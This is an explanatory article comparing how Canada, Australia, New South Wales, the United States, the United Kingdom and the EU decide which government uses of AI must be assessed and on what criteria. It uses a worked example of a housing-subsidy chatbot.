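# Frameworks for assessing AI systems in government: criteria, evidence and enforcement

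## What an assessment framework is and why governments have them

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort visa applications, estimate whether a payment is fraudulent, screen job candidates and answer questions from the public. An assessment framework is the set of rules a government uses to decide whether such a use is acceptable, which safeguards it needs and who must approve it. It consists of criteria (the properties officials judge a system on, such as accuracy, fairness or lawfulness), a procedure for judging the system against them, and rules about what follows from the result.

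Most government frameworks apply to a use case, meaning one AI system used for one purpose in one setting. The setting matters because software that is harmless in one office can be decisive in another. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, does not apply when federal staff use a language model to summarise a news article for colleagues. It does apply when the model summarises an applicant's file for the officer who decides eligibility, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

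### A worked case: the benefits chatbot

Suppose a housing agency wants a chatbot on its website to help people apply for a rent subsidy. The criteria might be that the chatbot states the eligibility rules correctly, works as well for people with limited English as for fluent writers, keeps what users type confidential, and is a lawful use of AI by the agency. Under the procedure, staff would record the chatbot's purpose, test it on realistic questions, identify who could be harmed by a wrong answer, and send this record to a reviewer. The consequence might be permission to launch, permission on condition that users can easily reach a human adviser, or refusal.

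The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs how US federal agencies run themselves, sets the rules for their use of AI in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes, including applications for critical federal benefits.

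The agency would therefore have to test the chatbot before launch. If it has no access to the underlying model, staff must test from outside, for example by querying the chatbot and observing the answers. They must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After launch, the Office of Management and Budget requires monitoring, operator training, human oversight, access to human review and appeal where appropriate, and a channel for feedback. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver, which is formal permission to operate without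 meeting a requirement.

The agency could also argue that the chatbot only explains the form, so it is not a principal basis for any decision. An official would have to put that determination in writing, and the chief AI officer could overturn it. Canadian officials would approach the same chatbot differently. Their directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs people to government websites. The housing chatbot lies between the two, and its status would probably depend largely on whether it begins to judge applicants, for instance by telling some that they do not qualify.

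New South Wales has applied its framework to EduChat, a chatbot for schools. According to Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, the EduChat team used the framework to identify high risks, and the agency advised on what else to consider before the system went live. Conversations touching on mental health were a particular concern. This account comes from the agency that runs the framework, and it includes no figures on how EduChat behaved once pupils were using it.

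### Why government use is different

Someone who needs a rent subsidy usually has only one agency to go to and cannot refuse its software without giving up the claim, whereas a customer who gets bad answers from a bank's chatbot can change banks.

Public bodies also make administrative decisions, which are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person may enter the country, whether a drug may go on sale, or whether to open an investigation into someone's conduct. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, generally requires them to act within those powers, treat people fairly, give reasons and allow some route of challenge. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* notes in its definition of procedural fairness that the degree of fairness required rises with the significance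 of the decision. A ministry that cannot explain why it refused a benefit may have acted unlawfully, even though a company can sell a product whose outputs nobody can explain.

Even if the law already demands all this, a separate framework can help catch errors that never reach an appeal. An appeal needs a decision to appeal against and a person who knows about it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify, and she never applies, a tribunal has no refusal to examine. The Office of Management and Budget's account of AI risks covers this kind of case, since it includes risks that arise when a system "silently declines to take an action". Only someone who tests the chatbot, before launch or while it runs, is likely to find the error.

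Governments have also lacked basic knowledge of their own systems. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) observed in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that few US agencies were explicitly required to disclose the automated systems they used, so both the public and governments depended on what journalists and records requests turned up. In New Orleans, Palantir gave the police its analytics platform for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After reporters revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Larger failures, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, have since become the standard examples in arguments for checking such systems before they reach the public.

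Officials need a framework because they cannot work out what to do from a general principle such as "fairness". Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe the US memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that are specific enough for agencies to follow and for central government to check compliance, but general enough to cover uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide. They suspect that any large, dispersed bureaucracy needs similar instruments.

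Governments adopt these frameworks partly to protect people, but also because they want to use more AI and regard public distrust as an obstacle. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) cites a finding that trust in AI is low and that building it would be a key way to enable government adoption. An official at Digital NSW said of the state's framework, "This is not about stopping the use of AI." Reisman and colleagues, with a different emphasis, wanted affected communities to be able to determine where, "or if", a system was acceptable. One framework can pursue both aims, but they conflict when a project that a minister has already announced does badly in its assessment.

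### Assessment, audit, assurance and certification

An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may affect and how. It begins before deployment, and the body that wants the system usually carries it out. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments complete a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers still describe what they built.

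An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against set criteria, usually after the fact. Assurance is broader and covers the activities throughout a system's life that give others justified confidence that it has the properties claimed for it. Certification is a formal statement, normally from an outside body, that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. Its value depends on what the standard covers, so certifying an organisation's procedures does not certify each system it runs.

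Audit and assurance are the hardest to tell apart. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the distinction from accounting, where an audit verifies a firm's statements and records, and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. In their account, an AI audit examines a system's outcomes after deployment, while assurance covers both process and outcomes from design onwards. They add that auditors establish what is wrong and which rules it breaks, whereas assurance professionals work with the team to fix it. On this view, audits are a large part of assurance.

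An auditor of the housing chatbot might sample its conversations six months after launch and compare its answers with the subsidy rules. Someone providing assurance would do that too, but would also have asked, well before launch, who updates the chatbot when the rules change and who reads the complaints.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that terminology varies. Other researchers write of end-to-end audits that cover all of development, or distinguish "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits", and together these include much the same work as assurance. Kim and colleagues chose "assurance" partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. They tried their method on two systems, one of them a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that the method can find problems, but it would take much longer studies to show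 whether it leads to better systems.

Governments also use the word "assurance" inconsistently, so readers of an official document have to check who does the work. New South Wales introduced its self-assessment tool as the AI Assurance Framework and renamed it the AI Assessment Framework in 2024. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is about the market for assurance from outside firms.

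### How the frameworks developed

The model came from environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and publish the results. The AI Now Institute's post *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) urged New York City's planned task force on automated decision systems to consider a similar approach. Shortly afterwards, in April 2018, Reisman and colleagues proposed it for such systems. They conceded that environmental statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but said the statements had made agencies more attentive and the public better informed.

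Their proposal had five elements:

- a self-assessment by the agency of existing and proposed systems;
- a process for outside researchers to review systems over time;
- public notice before the agency acquires a system;
- a period for public comment;
- a way for affected people to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

They wanted agencies to repeat the exercise regularly, for example every two years. They warned that without oversight it could become a formality.

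Canada was the first country to make assessment compulsory. Its directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It requires departments to assess their own systems and publish the results, with outside expert review for systems above the lowest impact level. The version in force in April 2024 had no public comment period. It let people challenge decisions in their own cases but gave them no separate right to challenge the assessment. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the questionnaire has changed several times, with officials adding questions on personal information and, in 2023, an analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics. By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

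The United Kingdom began with disclosure. Its 2021 algorithmic transparency standard is a template that public bodies use to publish what an algorithmic tool does and why they use it, and they do not have to pass a test to complete it.

New South Wales followed its 2020 AI ethics policy with a mandatory framework in March 2022. The Australian Government says this was the first time a government had mandated an assurance framework for AI, which is true only if Canada's compulsory impact assessment does not count as one. In 2024 the state linked its assessment tool to the review process for digital projects above 5 million Australian dollars and for smaller projects that carry high risk.

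Australia's national framework of 21 June 2024 is an agreement among the federal, state and territory governments. It takes its criteria from eight ethics principles that Australia adopted in 2019: human, societal and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. It adds five "cornerstones" of practice: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. Under the risk-based approach, agencies judge each case separately and keep paperwork to a minimum when the risk is low. To deal with disputes over what counts as AI, staff should consider whether assurance applies when the project team identifies AI, when a vendor advertises it, or when users or the public believe it is there. Each government writes its own detailed policies,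 so the consequences of a poor result depend on the jurisdiction.

In the United States, Congress called for guidance on federal use of AI in 2020 and again in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget issued it on 28 March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum on 3 April 2025. Friedler and Selbst compared the two and found more continuity than the politics would suggest. The new text merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one "high-impact" category, gave less weight to bias and equity, and dropped election systems and many educational uses from the list of uses presumed to qualify. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum practices. Friedler contributed to the first memorandum while at the White House, so she and Selbst have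 some stake in its survival, but the 2025 text confirms that this requirement remains.

A later memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to chatbots built on large language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for such models require compliance with the unbiased AI principles, and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the Office extends it.

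The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law that applies to private companies as well as public bodies. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that the Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including uses in essential public services, policing and border control. Most duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Once the high-risk duties apply, providers must check a system against the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment) before marketing it or putting it into service. Some deployers, the bodies that use a system, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights.

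### Voluntary frameworks beside the mandatory ones

Two general frameworks often appear alongside these government rules, and neither is binding by itself. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, describes characteristics of trustworthy AI and organises risk management under four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the context of use and the people it may affect), measure (testing and tracking risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them). Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 items under these functions, the first of which is to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply.

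ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines that control how an organisation develops and uses AI. An organisation that adopts the standard must assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, run internal audits and keep improving the system. It can also hire an outside body to certify that it does so.

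Kim and colleagues class both as tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. A housing agency could not use either to determine whether its chatbot may go live or who must sign off on it, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification would cover the agency's management system without testing the chatbot's answers. Binding frameworks can still draw on their methods. The Australian Government, for instance, says governments should align their approaches with standards including ISO/IEC 42001 "where practical".

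## Which uses of AI must be assessed

Before anyone judges a system's accuracy or fairness, an official has to decide whether the framework applies to it. If it doesn't, the agency needs no impact assessment, reviewer or sign-off under the framework, although privacy law, security rules and other general duties still apply. The agency that wants the system usually makes this decision itself. In Britain, each organisation maps its own algorithmic tools against the scope policy, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (UK Government, 2025).

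### Six scope tests

Canada's directive on automated decisions applies only when a use meets all of these conditions:

- a federal department uses the system;
- the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since;
- the system makes or supports an administrative decision;
- it replaces or assists human judgment;
- it is in production, so its outputs affect real people.

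Under the Government of Canada's interpretation, a system "supports" a decision even if it only gives information to the officer who decides, so adding a human decision-maker does not take the system out of scope. The judgment condition excludes some simple software, such as a filter that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age. The directive binds about 97 institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which administers federal taxes, because of the agency's founding law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* noted that the directive then left out automated decisions about federal employees. The current guide includes them.

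In Australia's federal policy, meeting one condition is enough. Under the appendices that begin with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, a use is in scope if any of these is true:

- the use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these;
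- the public may deal directly with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review;
- the AI's design involves personal, sensitive or security classified information;
- the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, has designated the use as an elevated risk.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check every new use against this list during design and document the answer. The DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) instructs officers to tick each criterion that applies, which gives a clearer picture of the types of AI use across government. A use is not in scope simply because it is in a sensitive field such as health or policing, but officials should look at it more carefully.

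In the US, government AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something the Office of Management and Budget lists, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, employment or government services. A separate list sets out purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, but it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action.

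New South Wales has had the widest rule. Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* describes a framework that every use of AI in the state government had to go through, and Apolitical, an online network for public servants, adds that this included uses outside any formal project. The state narrowed the rule in August 2026. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that agencies must still register every use of AI, but must assess a use only when the registration process shows that an assessment is required. Officials may find conflicting instructions, because an undated Digital NSW web page, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the older rule that agencies deploying systems with AI components must complete an assessment.

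The UK transparency standard requires a published record rather than an assessment, but departments must still decide which tools are in scope. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect, or that interacts directly with the public. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive, but may be in scope when a department uses it on paper application forms, because it could disadvantage people with unusual handwriting. Models that forecast demand for a service are out of scope because they are not used to decide anything about a particular person. The duty covers only central government, so Camden Council does not have to publish a record for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling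 behind on rent, even though the tool seems to meet the test.

The EU's AI Act lists particular uses as high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. Classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intends for the system, whereas the other frameworks start from what the agency does with it.

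### "Principal basis" and "material influence"

Most of these tests depend partly on how much the AI contributes to a decision. Canada sets the lowest threshold, since any assistance to an officer's judgment counts. The British test is "significant influence", which the UK Government defines broadly enough to include tools that meaningfully assist a decision, for example by sorting or scoring cases. The American test, "principal basis", is the hardest to satisfy.

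A benefits officer might handle forty claims a day, use AI to condense each file to one page, and refuse a claim whose summary leaves out a doctor's letter. If the officer never opened the file, the summary supplied every fact behind the refusal and so seems to have been its principal basis, even though the agency could argue that the officer applied the eligibility rules and the summary was only an aid.

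The Office of Management and Budget gives no rule for choosing between these readings. It directs agencies to evaluate the AI's specific output and its potential risks, and accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. It also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so the officer's signature does not determine whether the AI is high-impact. An agency could gather evidence by logging how often officers open the original documents, though the memorandum does not require this. The phrase "a principal basis" also allows for more than one, so a fraud score could qualify alongside an investigator's notes.

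The memorandum's description of risk includes risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, but its scope test is narrower. The Office of Management and Budget therefore recognises that a bad summary can do harm, yet an agency need not apply the minimum safeguards if it decides that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision.

Australia's policy does not define "materially influence". The gap matters less there, because a use needs to meet only one criterion, and almost any system that reads claimants' files will meet the one on personal data. In the EU, material influence matters mainly for the exception, which does not cover listed systems that materially influence the outcome of a decision.

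### Five uses under the six tests

The table assumes that the framework covers the body using the system. For Canada and Australia, "In" means that the use needs an assessment. For the US it means that the use counts as high-impact, for the EU that it counts as high-risk, and for the UK that it needs a published record. "Open" means that the answer is unclear from the framework's text.

| Framework | Grammar checker | Assistant that drafts emails | Summaries of case files for a benefits officer | Fraud-risk score | Face matching by officers in the street |
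|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Out | Out | In | In | In |
| Australia (federal) | Out, as incidental use | Open: depends on the data and on human review | In | In | In, except for intelligence work |
| United States | Out | Out | Open: is the summary a principal basis? | Presumed in; open if the score is a minor factor | Presumed in; open if the match is a minor factor |
| New South Wales (since August 2026) | Open: may be too minor to register as a use | Register; assessment open | Register; assessment open | Register; assessment open | Register; assessment open |
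| United Kingdom | Out | Out | In | In | In |
| European Union | Out | Out | Open: may count as preparation | In if it helps decide whether to grant, cut or reclaim benefits | Open: depends on whether the matching is "remote" |

The frameworks largely agree that grammar checkers do not have to be assessed. The Digital Transformation Agency lists grammar checks in off-the-shelf software as an example of incidental use, and the Government of Canada excludes the use of AI to draft documents from its directive.

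The email assistant is a harder case because staff can use the same product for many purposes. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies treat a product such as Microsoft Copilot as one complex use, with the safeguards that its riskiest function needs, or assess each function separately, with its own accountable owner. Treating it as one use is simpler but applies unnecessary safeguards to harmless functions. Separate assessment is more precise if the agency knows what its staff do with the product.

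The frameworks differ most on tools that summarise case files. The Government of Canada gives this use as an example of what its directive covers. The UK policy also covers tools that summarise submissions from the public for officials who then make decisions. An American agency could reasonably decide either way on whether such a tool must be assessed. A European provider could argue that the tool is exempt because it only prepares the officer's assessment, unless the summaries amount to profiling.

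Fraud detection in government services is on the US list of presumed high-impact purposes. The test covers actions as well as decisions, so an agency arguing that its fraud score only helps investigators choose which claims to examine would also have to show that the score was not a principal basis for opening the investigation.

Which rules apply to police face matching depends first on which body employs the officers. The American memorandum does not bind city police, and British police forces are outside the mandatory part of the transparency standard. The EU Act does cover local police. It bans them from using live remote identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for certain missing people. It defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, so it is less clear whether the definition covers an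 officer who stops someone and photographs their face.

### The case for a narrow scope and for a wide one

Supporters of a narrow scope want officials to focus on uses where harm is likely. Digital NSW reports that its previous assessment took more than 40 hours and needed a lot of specialist input, which was a barrier for low-risk uses. At 40 hours each, a department would need 40,000 hours to assess 1,000 minor uses. A case study that Apolitical produced with help from AI cites unnamed reviewers who found the New South Wales framework demanding for small teams.

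The case for checking every use is that an agency cannot otherwise know which ones are harmless. Even the Australian federal policy, which excludes incidental uses, requires a documented check of each new use. A government can shorten the check, however. The redesigned New South Wales assessment begins with 16 questions and takes 15 minutes, according to Digital NSW, so assessing 1,000 uses would take 250 hours. Digital NSW designed the questionnaire, and it does not compare the problems that the long and short versions find.

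Those who favour a wide scope argue that a system's owners misjudge its harm. The team that builds a summariser sees the hours it saves but may never meet the people whose claims officers wrongly refuse after reading its summaries. Owners may also have reasons to prefer a lower classification, and some US agencies reclassified systems before the 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum practices. A wider rule only partly solves this, because the same owners usually fill in the longer assessment form, but the form makes them answer specific questions about data, autonomy and decisions, and leaves a record that someone else can check.

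Advocates of a wide scope also argue that the use of a tool can change gradually. Staff may start with an assistant that drafts emails, then ask it to condense a complaint, and later ask which complaints deserve an investigation. Advocates of a narrow scope can reply that agencies should reassess a use when it changes. Australian agencies must check an out-of-scope use again after any material change in its scope, usage or operation. But an officer can begin pasting case files into an approved assistant without new software or a new contract, so nobody may notice the change unless the agency monitors how staff use the tool.

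Briefly checking every use of AI and fully assessing only some largely answers the objection about cost, while keeping a record of tools that may gradually change. Australia's federal government and New South Wales have both moved towards this arrangement. It still depends on the brief check covering the right things.

### What the tests leave out

Exemptions for pilots differ between countries. Suppose an agency tries a fraud score on 500 real claims for three months. The Canadian directive applies because the outputs affect real clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) replaced an exclusion for "test environments" with one for systems used solely for research and experimentation. The UK duty also covers pilots. Australia exempts early experiments only if they do not commit the agency to proceeding, risk harming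 anyone, or add privacy or security risks, so this trial would probably need an assessment.

In the United States, the agency could run the same trial without meeting the minimum practices in full. The trial must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget sets no maximum number of months or people. An agency looking for fraud could argue that letting suspects opt out would defeat the purpose of the trial.

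National security exemptions are broader, and some depend on the organisation and others on the system. The US memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies need not apply the minimum practices to their other AI. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) excludes the intelligence functions of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs, so the policy can apply to some of a department's uses of the same face-matching software and not to others.

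Canada exempts national security systems too, but encourages departments to comply with as many requirements as they safely can, and notes that they can sometimes publish an impact assessment. Britain's transparency standard covers the Ministry of Defence, but the ministry can leave out sensitive details on the same grounds as in a response to a freedom of information request. It can also withhold an entire record if it could not publicly confirm that the tool exists.

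Simple automation can escape assessment because it isn't classed as AI. The Office of Management and Budget says no system is too simple to count as AI, but it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Canada includes rule-based systems when they replace or assist judgment, but excludes those that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. That exclusion works well only if the formula itself is lawful. Western Australia requires agencies to assess rule-based systems. In *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*, iTnews linked this requirement to what the federal government learnt from Robodebt.

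New South Wales is less clear on this point. Its August 2026 policy excludes automation that follows predefined logic and does not generate predictions or recommendations for decisions, and gives deterministic rule-based processes as an example. It is unclear whether this excludes a fixed set of rules that recommends refusing a claim. Digital NSW's *NSW automation guide* instructs all agencies to use the AI assessment framework when they automate work.

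Suppliers sometimes add AI features to software an agency already uses, so the agency gains AI without starting a project or buying anything. The US definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. A word processor may now offer to summarise a claimant's file, and it is unclear from the text whether the exclusion covers that function. New South Wales once had a similar exemption for widely available commercial AI that agencies did not customise, but Western Australia required assessment of common tools such as large language models, according to iTnews.

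The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to monitor changes by vendors and suggests using contracts to obtain information about updates. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority reports no current use of AI, but in late 2025 it committed to monitoring authorised software for embedded AI and encouraging staff to report any they found, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority*, a page that follows the authority's public statements about AI.

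Older systems often have more time to comply. Australian agencies must begin assessing new uses by 15 December 2026, but have until 30 April 2027 to check existing ones and apply the policy to them. The US memorandum covers new and existing AI, and gave agencies until April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses. In Canada, a department can keep running a system from 2018 without an assessment as long as it makes only minor changes, such as security patches and routine retraining. The directive applies if the department upgrades the system's analysis or uses it on a different group of clients.

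## The ethical and practical criteria

Most frameworks emphasize ethical criteria such as fairness and privacy, which concern how a system treats people. They also include practical criteria, which concern whether the agency has a problem that AI would solve, the legal power to use it, and the money and staff to run it.

### Four lists compared

Australia's federal assessment tool follows the country's eight AI Ethics Principles. New South Wales had a policy with five principles of its own, which the state's Agency for Clinical Innovation said agencies "cannot breach". Gliddon reports that the state replaced that policy in August 2026 and adopted the eight national principles. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) has seven principles. The US memorandum on high-impact AI sets minimum practices that agencies must follow, rather than a list of values.

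| Subject | Australia | New South Wales (until August 2026) | United Kingdom (December 2025) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Community benefit | Societal impact | Expected benefit compared with the existing process |
| Environment | Part of wellbeing | Not named | Environmental sustainability | No separate practice |
| Rights and dignity | Human-centred values | Not named | Part of fairness, privacy and societal impact | Effects on civil rights |
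| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness | Fairness | Effects on civil rights |
| Privacy and security | Privacy protection and security | Privacy and security | Privacy; security is part of safety | Effects on privacy |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety | Part of privacy and security | Safety | Testing before launch, then monitoring |
| Openness | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency | No separate practice |
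| Challenging a result | Contestability | Part of transparency | Part of accountability | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Human oversight; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Operators' skills | A question under reliability and safety | Not named | Part of accountability and societal impact | Operator training |

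Only Britain makes environmental sustainability a separate principle. Under its framework, teams should consider how much electricity and water a system uses, whether a smaller model would do, and what happens to old hardware. The earlier British framework had three principles (fairness, accountability and transparency), and officials recently added four more, including sustainability, after hearing from more than 100 users across government, according to the UK Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). They planned a further version for the first half of 2026.

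Australia's first principle, wellbeing, includes the environment, but it is the only one of the eight principles without its own section in the Digital Transformation Agency's assessment tool. Officers consider it mainly when they describe the benefits they expect, and they do not have to estimate how much energy the system will use.

Contestability means that people can challenge a result that affects them. Of the three lists of principles, only Australia's gives it a separate heading. Under that heading, the Digital Transformation Agency explains "materially influenced", a phrase the federal policy does not define. AI has materially influenced an action if it automated all or part of the action with little human oversight, or was likely to influence the action, for instance by recommending a decision or providing substantive analysis. A summary of a claimant's file could meet this test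 if it does more than shorten the documents.

The American approach makes compliance easier to check. An inspector can establish whether an agency tested its chatbot or trained the staff who run it, whereas "human-centred values" can be interpreted in many ways. But an agency can carry out a required action and still miss important problems. The housing agency from the earlier example might test its chatbot on 500 questions, all in fluent English, and learn nothing about how well it serves people who write English badly. A fairness principle at least gives a reviewer grounds to ask for more testing.

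New South Wales now tries to automate the step from ethical principles to practical checks. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* describes a system that builds the principles into the assessment's logic, which helps agencies see when they need bias testing, accessibility checks or human-rights screening.

### The practical criteria

The Digital Transformation Agency asks officers to start by describing the problem without mentioning AI. Its example is an agency that receives so many public submissions that staff cannot engage with the details in time. For the housing agency, "we have no chatbot" would be a poor description because it assumes the solution. "A third of applicants leave out a document, which delays their claims by two weeks" would be better, and might lead the team to redesign the form. The UK Government has a similar rule that a team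 should consider something else if it cannot explain how data or AI solves a defined problem.

Next, officers outline alternatives without AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency notes may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. The housing team could rewrite the form, build a calculator that applies the eligibility rules, or hire two more people to answer the phone. Comparing AI only with the existing process is not enough, because a chatbot can be better than the current form but worse than a rewritten one.

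The Western Australian Government goes a little further in its form, asking applicants how AI is preferable to the alternatives and what benefits would be lost without the project. Digital NSW's *AI Ethics Policy*, since replaced, had the strictest wording and required AI to be the most appropriate solution to the problem. Officers using the federal tool need only "briefly outline" the alternatives and do not have to cost them, so a team that has already chosen a product can probably meet the requirement in a paragraph.

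Officers must also explain the expected benefits, using either measures that staff can check after launch or a qualitative case that AI suits the task. For the chatbot, the share of applications that arrive complete would be a better measure than the number of conversations, which would show only how much people use it. The agency would need to have recorded that share before launch for comparison.

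Governments have reason to insist that forecasts in assessments are checked later. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists "hype" among the barriers to digital government and gives as an example a supposed saving of £45 billion a year. The committee thought that such projections encouraged people to believe the government would reward over-optimism. A forecast in an assessment form could have the same effect if nobody checks it a year later.

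#### Legal authority

An agency generally needs express authority in legislation before it uses AI to automate an administrative decision under an Act of Parliament, and the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to get legal advice in these cases. When an Act assigns a decision to a minister, a minister who relies on AI output without properly validating it may not have carried out that duty. Officials also have a general duty of care and diligence, which they may breach by failing to check the system's output.

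Legal authority differs from the other criteria because good scores elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. If a system makes decisions without legal authority, they are unlawful, however accurate, fair or popular the system is. The Digital Transformation Agency warns at the start of its guidance that completing the assessment does not supply that authority. The tool's question on legal authority applies only to automated decisions under an Act, so a team whose system advises a human officer skips it, although a later question covers relevant laws in general. The Attorney-General's Department is working on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in response to the royal commission on Robodebt.

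#### Cost

The Australian tool has no question about cost. Cost comes up mainly as a possible advantage of not using AI. The American impact assessment includes costs. In New South Wales, Digital NSW plans to add material on weighing the cost of building a system against its benefits.

The omission matters because AI can create work as well as save it. Suppose the housing chatbot answers 20,000 questions a year and saves staff five minutes on each, or about 1,667 hours. Staff then spend five minutes checking each of 2,000 conversations, which takes 167 hours. If the chatbot gives 400 people a wrong answer and each error takes two hours to correct, staff lose another 800 hours. The saving falls to 700 hours, and the agency must still pay for software, training and security. An agency would need real figures to know whether the chatbot was worth having. Even central government may not have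 them. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that poor data on digital spending prevented the British government from making informed decisions.

#### Staff who can run the system

The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that operators should, as a baseline, be able to:

- understand the system's limitations;
- monitor it well enough to notice errors and unexpected behaviour;
- recognise the tendency to rely too much on its output;
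- interpret the output correctly;
- decide when to disregard, override or reverse it.

It also recommends that agencies buying a model work out what skills they need to maintain it and whether they have those skills in-house. The UK Government says that the people accountable for a project need the authority to change it as well as the expertise.

Training will not help much if the job leaves no time to use it. A benefits officer with forty claims a day may know that summaries leave things out and still not have time to open the files. An assessor should ask how many cases each officer will handle once the system is running, especially if the business case assumes the number will rise.

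### Whether the system works at all

Several of these practical questions are about whether the system works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that researchers and policymakers often consider whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. They examined AI failures and classified the causes. Some systems had an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. Others had engineering faults, failed in conditions their developers had not expected, or lacked abilities that their vendors had advertised.

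Their case for asking first whether a system works is partly logical. A fraud score that picks claims at random will flag every group at about the same rate, so it could pass one common test of fairness while sending investigators after innocent people for no reason. Explaining the score to those people, or encrypting their data, would not make it worth using. Asking this first is also practical, because if the system does not work, the agency can skip the rest of the assessment.

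Whether a system works is hard to settle before the ethical questions, because someone has to decide what the system is for and how many errors are acceptable, and those decisions involve values. A fraud score that finds 90% of false claims by flagging half of all honest claimants works for an agency that counts only recovered money. A system can also be objectionable because it works well, as when more accurate face recognition makes it easier to track people. It is best to treat function as a condition that a system must meet before anything else can justify it, and to give the affected public some say in what counts as working.

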